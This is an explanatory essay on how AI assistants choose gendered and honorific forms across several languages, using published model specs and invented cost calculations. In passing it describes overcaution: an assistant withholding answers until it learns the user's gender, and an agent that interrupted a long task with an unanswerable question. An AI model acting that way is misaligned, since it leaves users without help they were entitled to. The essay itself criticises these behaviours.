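Korean speech levels mostly change the ending of a sentence, while Javanese levels change ordinary words throughout it. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) describes four main levels and gives a sentence about a woman called Srini eating *pecel*, a vegetable dish.

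| Level | "Ate" | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| *Ngoko* | *mangan* | Equals, or people of lower status |
| *Ngoko alus* | *dhahar* | Someone of slightly higher status, while staying informal |
| *Krama* | *nedha* | Someone of higher status, or a stranger |
| *Krama alus* | *dhahar* | Someone of much higher status, or a very formal occasion |

In Javanese, even the word for "me" depends on the level of formality, so an assistant can't say much about itself before choosing a level. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for Indonesian languages, gives *aku* as the casual word and *kula* as the formal one, and warns that the wrong level may seem impolite or awkward.

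Farhansyah and colleagues collected 4,024 Javanese sentences labelled by honorific level and wrote 160 scenarios for conversations between people with given social roles. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, struggled with most levels and favoured certain ones. This may be partly because most existing collections of Javanese text are unbalanced between levels.

The scenarios also show why copying the user, a reasonable rule for *tu* and *vous*, can fail in Javanese. A student speaks to a teacher in *krama alus*, and the teacher may answer in *ngoko*. It isn't obvious which of the two an assistant acting as a tutor should use.

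### Is it safer to be too polite?

When an assistant doesn't know a user's gender, neither the masculine nor the feminine form is a safer guess. Status is easier in one way, because Korean and Bengali both have a polite form that suits most adult strangers. A casual form can insult someone who expected respect, while the polite form usually just sounds stiff to someone who preferred the casual one. If the insult is five times as bad as the stiffness, the polite form is the better choice unless more than five in six users would prefer the casual one.

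Politeness can also offend. *Mind your own esteemed business* (Brown, 2013) analyses Korean television dramas in which characters use honorifics to mock close friends and family, and to be rude to adult strangers. An honorific alone can convey the sarcasm. Brown concludes that honorifics aren't "deferential" in an absolute sense, because their effect depends on what the people involved expect. Scripted dialogue probably exaggerates this, and few users would suspect a chatbot of sarcasm in its first reply. The risk is higher when an assistant drafts a message for a user to send. If she always writes to her brother in *hae* and the draft is in *hapsyo*, he could easily think she is joking or angry.

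Rewording also helps less than it does with gender. A Korean dashboard can display *Yeollyo bujok* ("Low fuel"), two nouns with no verb ending, just as a French app can display "Abonnement activé". But a conversation needs complete sentences, and no Korean speech level is neutral, not even *haeyo*. A Korean assistant has to choose one in its first complete sentence, while a French assistant can often write several sentences before it needs a word that depends on the user's gender.

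## When an assistant should ask during a conversation

A Hebrew speaker who asks how to reset a password doesn't expect to be asked about gender first. But in a two-hour cooking lesson, the assistant might use fifty gendered verbs, and asking once at the start could help it get them all right. Developers' published rules give general guidance on when to ask. In cases like these, it can also help to roughly weigh the interruption against the mistakes a question could prevent.

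### OpenAI's rules on asking

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this rule as a "guideline", the weakest kind, in the February 2025 version. The October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explains that contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can override a guideline. A user who types "just the text, please" has therefore given the model a good reason not to ask.

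The same version says the model should consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask about those as appropriate. By that test, an assistant might be justified in asking about the writer's gender for a Polish cover letter, but not for a list of film titles.

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article prepared with AI assistance on a German site for IT professionals, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. In the Spec's example, an agent that automatically pays bills will check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) adds that the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous question if it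 can. For a short translation, that would mean giving both the masculine and feminine forms.

KIberblick describes two more rules that affect forms of address. First, the model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. An Italian who writes *sono stanca* ("I'm tired") has used a feminine ending, but the model is inferring that the user is a woman. Second, an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority. Developers rank above users, so if a bank's prompt specifies *Sie*, the model will still use *Sie* with a customer who writes *du*.

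That last rule is hard to apply to the family tablet set to the feminine. If someone types *sono stanco*, with a masculine ending, the assistant would keep using the feminine under a strict reading, because the stored preference is explicit and the new one is inferred. But another family member may have set that preference. The assistant could switch to the masculine and say so, which would satisfy the rule about disclosing assumptions.

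Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style rules in October, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. A new default covers following social norms. Both changes suit the choice between *tu* and *vous* better than one fixed rule for every language would, although a first message may not show which the user prefers. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

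These are general rules, and applying them to a Hebrew verb or a German pronoun is an inference.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which develops Claude, relies more on judgment than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. For instance, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from.

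They also ask Claude to respect preferences that users wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. The form of address seems to be one of these preferences. A woman who wants help with a recipe in Hebrew probably wouldn't ask for feminine verbs, but she would notice masculine ones. If she uses feminine forms for herself, Claude can address her with them without asking.

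Askell and colleagues warn against "watered-down" help that hedges everything, and don't regard unhelpfulness as automatically safe. An assistant that withheld every Hebrew answer until it knew the user's gender would be a fair example of what they want to avoid.

They are also wary of rigid rules because training a model on a narrow behaviour can change how it behaves elsewhere. A model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, for example, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. By the same reasoning, a model trained to ask for everyone's gender might start asking about other details that don't affect the answer. They think fixed rules make most sense when mistakes are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. A mistaken masculine verb might be that serious in a letter to an employer, but not in a recipe.

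### A cost comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a conversation will contain *n* forced forms. The assistant's default has a probability *p* of being wrong for this user, and each wrong form has a cost *w*. Rewording a sentence to avoid a forced form costs *r* in stiffness or length, and asking costs *q*, once. The expected costs are then:

- Using the default: *npw*
- Rewording: *nr*
- Asking: *q*

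All the numbers here are invented. Let *p* = 0.5, *w* = 1, *r* = 0.1 and *q* = 3, so that one question is as bad as three wrong verbs.

| Forced forms | Default | Rewording | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (resetting a password) | 1 | **0.2** | 3 |
| 12 (repairing a washing machine) | 6 | **1.2** | 3 |
| 50 (a cooking lesson) | 25 | 5 | **3** |

Asking is better than the default once *n* is greater than *q*/(*pw*), which is 6 here, and better than rewording once *n* is greater than *q*/*r*, which is 30. Rewording is better than the default whenever *r* is less than *pw*, however long the conversation is, so it is clearly better where the language has natural neutral sentences.

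The comparison assumes that the twelfth rewording carries no greater penalty than the first. This is unrealistic for Hebrew, where a long series of infinitives sounds bureaucratic. If the penalty is 0.1 for the first rewording, 0.2 for the second and so on, the total for *n* rewordings is 0.05*n*(*n* + 1). The twelve rewordings in the washing-machine answer then have a total penalty of 7.8, which is worse than asking and even worse than the default. Under this assumption, asking becomes the best policy at eight forced forms.

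Evidence about the user changes the result much more. Once someone has written *ani ovedet* ("I work", feminine), the chance that feminine forms are wrong might be 0.02. Using feminine forms for fifty verbs would then produce one wrong form on average, so asking would waste the user's time. The assistant should look for such evidence first and consider asking only if there is none.

Formality works differently, because mistakes are less serious when the default is polite. Suppose a Korean assistant uses *haeyo*, the informal polite style, 30% of users would prefer another style, and each unwanted ending adds a burden of only 0.2. The expected burden over fifty sentences is then 50 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3, the same as the burden of asking. The assistant can't avoid the choice by rewording, since every full sentence needs a speech level. So asking about formality gains little even in a long conversation,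 and the user may reveal the answer anyway by writing casually.

### Committing and inviting correction

A fourth policy is to guess and invite the user to correct the guess. After drafting a Polish cover letter, an assistant could add, "I've written this in the feminine. Tell me if it should be masculine." The user gets the letter immediately and doesn't have to do anything if the guess is right.

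A ChatGPT feature works on the same principle. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking could show a plan when it started work, so that users could redirect it before it finished. Such a plan could include the line "Instructions in Hebrew, feminine singular".

The policy fails when people don't speak up. Let *c* be the cost of the invitation, *s* the probability that a wrongly addressed user corrects the assistant, and *m* the number of forced forms that come before the correction. The expected cost is

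*c* + *pw*[*sm* + (1 − *s*)*n*]

With *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 2, the cooking lesson gives these results:

| Wrongly addressed users who speak up | Cost over 50 forced forms |
|---|---|
| All | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 23.1 |

Asking has a penalty of 3, so this policy is better than asking only if at least 94% of wrongly addressed users object. Announcing the guess in a plan, before any wrong form appears, lowers that threshold only to 90%, because most of the policy's penalty comes from users who never object.

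Some users will probably not correct a wrong guess. Some women will take the masculine as a convention and see nothing to correct, and a German whom the assistant calls *du* may find it awkward to insist on *Sie*. Someone who can't read the cover letter's Polish can learn about the guess only from the note beneath it, so the note has to be in a language that person knows. A developer who judged a default by the number of complaints would count all these users as satisfied.

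The invitation is safer when attached to neutral wording than to a guess. The assistant starts with infinitives and mentions once that it can use masculine or feminine verbs if the user prefers. If a share *s* of all users reply, the expected penalty is *c* + *r*[*sm* + (1 − *s*)*n*], using the original fixed penalty of 0.1 per rewording. For the cooking lesson, this is 3.1 when half reply, almost the same as asking. This approach beats silent rewording even if only 11% reply. People who ignore the offer get somewhat stiff Hebrew, which is a much smaller problem than fifty verbs in the wrong gender.

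The assistant should make the offer only once. In March 2026, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to cut down on teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…". A reminder about verb endings after every recipe step would add similar clutter.

### The average hides who pays

In the cooking lesson, the masculine default has an average penalty of 25, although the penalty is 0 for each man and 50 for each woman.

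This matters most when one group is small. Suppose 95% of a woodworking app's users are men. Over fifty forced forms, the masculine default imposes an average burden of 2.5, slightly less than asking, so a developer who minimised the average would choose it. Compared with asking, that would spare each man a burden of 3 and add 47 to each woman's. A developer could instead compare the greatest burden each policy places on any man or woman, which is 50 for the default, 5 for rewording and 3 for asking. By that measure, the masculine default is worse than rewording in every conversation where a wrong form is a greater burden than a rewording.

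A non-binary user may fare worst under a policy of asking, even though asking is meant to help. If the assistant offers only masculine and feminine, and both are wrong, the user bears a burden of 3 from the question and 50 from the wrongly gendered verbs. Adding neutral wording as a third answer reduces the total to 8, but using neutral wording from the start, without asking, would have reduced it to 5.

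The Israeli exam studies can't give a realistic value for *w*, because they measured maths scores rather than how people feel about an assistant. A developer could estimate the ratio of *q* to *w* by asking test users to choose between answering a question and seeing some number of wrong forms, then varying the number. The developer would need to report women's and men's answers separately, since an average would hide the problem again.

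### When the question itself is the problem

Many people can answer a question about verb endings in a second, but answering could be much riskier for a transgender user who hasn't told anyone, or for someone using a work account that an employer can read.

The question is less intrusive if it is about which grammatical forms to use rather than whether the user is a man or a woman. In Hebrew, the assistant can ask *Lifnot bilshon zachar o bilshon nekeva?* ("Address in the masculine or the feminine?"), which uses an infinitive and so doesn't itself require a gender. The answer will usually still reveal the user's gender, so the user should be able to skip the question and get neutral wording, much as the French judges suggested for rail customers' titles. The assistant should also answer the user's first request before it asks anything.

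Asking also leads users to expect that the assistant will use their answer. Suppose it slips back into the masculine in 5% of the fifty forms, or 2.5 times, and that this is wrong for half of users. If a wrong form carries a penalty of 3 after someone has answered a question about it, instead of the usual 1, the total penalty for asking is 6.75, compared with 6 for rewording with the same slip rate. A developer should therefore check that the model reliably uses the answer before letting it ask.

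Long conversations make that harder. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec explains that ChatGPT may drop part of a conversation that is too long for the model to process. If the answer was in that part, the assistant could go back to its default or ask again. Saving the answer would help, but under the 2026 rules that KIberblick describes, the model shouldn't turn a request made in one context into a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, a woman may ask for masculine verbs only because she is writing dialogue for a male character. The assistant can deal with both problems by asking whether to use the same form in future. Otherwise, ten long conversations could mean ten questions, at a total cost of 30.

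A preference right for the chat may also be wrong for a message to someone else. KIberblick gives the Spec's example of a user who has told the model she is pregnant, which a draft to her colleagues must not reveal. Grammar can disclose something just as private. A transgender woman might ask her assistant to address her in the feminine but still use masculine forms at work. If the assistant drafts *Wysłałam plik* ("I sent the file", feminine) for her Polish colleagues, one letter could reveal what she hasn't told them. Here *w* might be 200 instead of 1, so even a 5% chance of error has an expected loss of 10, and asking is justified even for a single verb. *Plik w załączniku* ("File attached") is still better, because it reveals nothing and has almost no downside.

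### Voice assistants

On a screen, the assistant can put a question below its answer, where the user can ignore it. A voice assistant has to ask the question aloud and wait for a reply, perhaps while the user is driving. If that doubles *q* to 6, asking beats rewording only after 60 forced forms instead of 30. An invitation to correct a guess is also less useful in speech, because a listener who misses it can't look back.

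Speech also changes *n*. It lowers *n* in French, where *abonné* and *abonnée* sound the same, and raises it in Hebrew, where ordinary spelling leaves out vowels that a voice assistant has to pronounce. The best policy for the text version of a Hebrew assistant may therefore not suit the spoken one.

An assistant shouldn't infer gender from the pitch of a user's voice instead of asking, because men's and women's voices overlap in pitch, and pitch doesn't show which grammatical forms the user has chosen. If a Hebrew speaker says *ani rotza* ("I want", feminine), the assistant should use feminine forms, however deep the voice is. Until the speaker has used a gendered word, starting with neutral phrasing is better than guessing from the voice.

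### Agents working without a user

A question is much more disruptive when nobody is there to answer it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI models, quotes a reviewer who asked an agent running GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours later, the agent had stopped work to ask which of two obscure video files one of its internal processes used, which the reviewer couldn't have known.

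There may be no user to ask. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec notes that when developers build on its models, the model can't determine whether there is a separate end user, and that an application may need output in a precise format. If an online shop's software requests a Hebrew product description and the assistant asks about the reader's gender, that question could end up on the product page.

On the other hand, an agent's mistakes can be harder to undo. Once an agent has sent an email with the wrong greeting, nobody can correct it the way a user can correct a mistaken masculine verb in a chat. OpenAI's agent principles from September 2025, summarised in its release notes, favour reversible approaches and require the model to minimise and disclose irreversible actions.

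Suppose a user tells an assistant to email K. Nowak, a Polish letting agent, about a flat and then goes to bed. To write the email, the assistant might have to choose the user's gender, Nowak's gender and a level of formality. It could have asked the user's gender before the user left, along with anything else it needed to know. Asking about Nowak's gender probably wouldn't have helped, since the user may know only the initial and surname. So the assistant should write *Dzień dobry, proszę o informację, czy mieszkanie jest nadal dostępne* ("Good morning, please let me know whether the flat is still available"), which is polite and marks neither person's gender. If a later email can't avoid a gendered form, the assistant can leave that one as a draft and carry on with the rest of the work.
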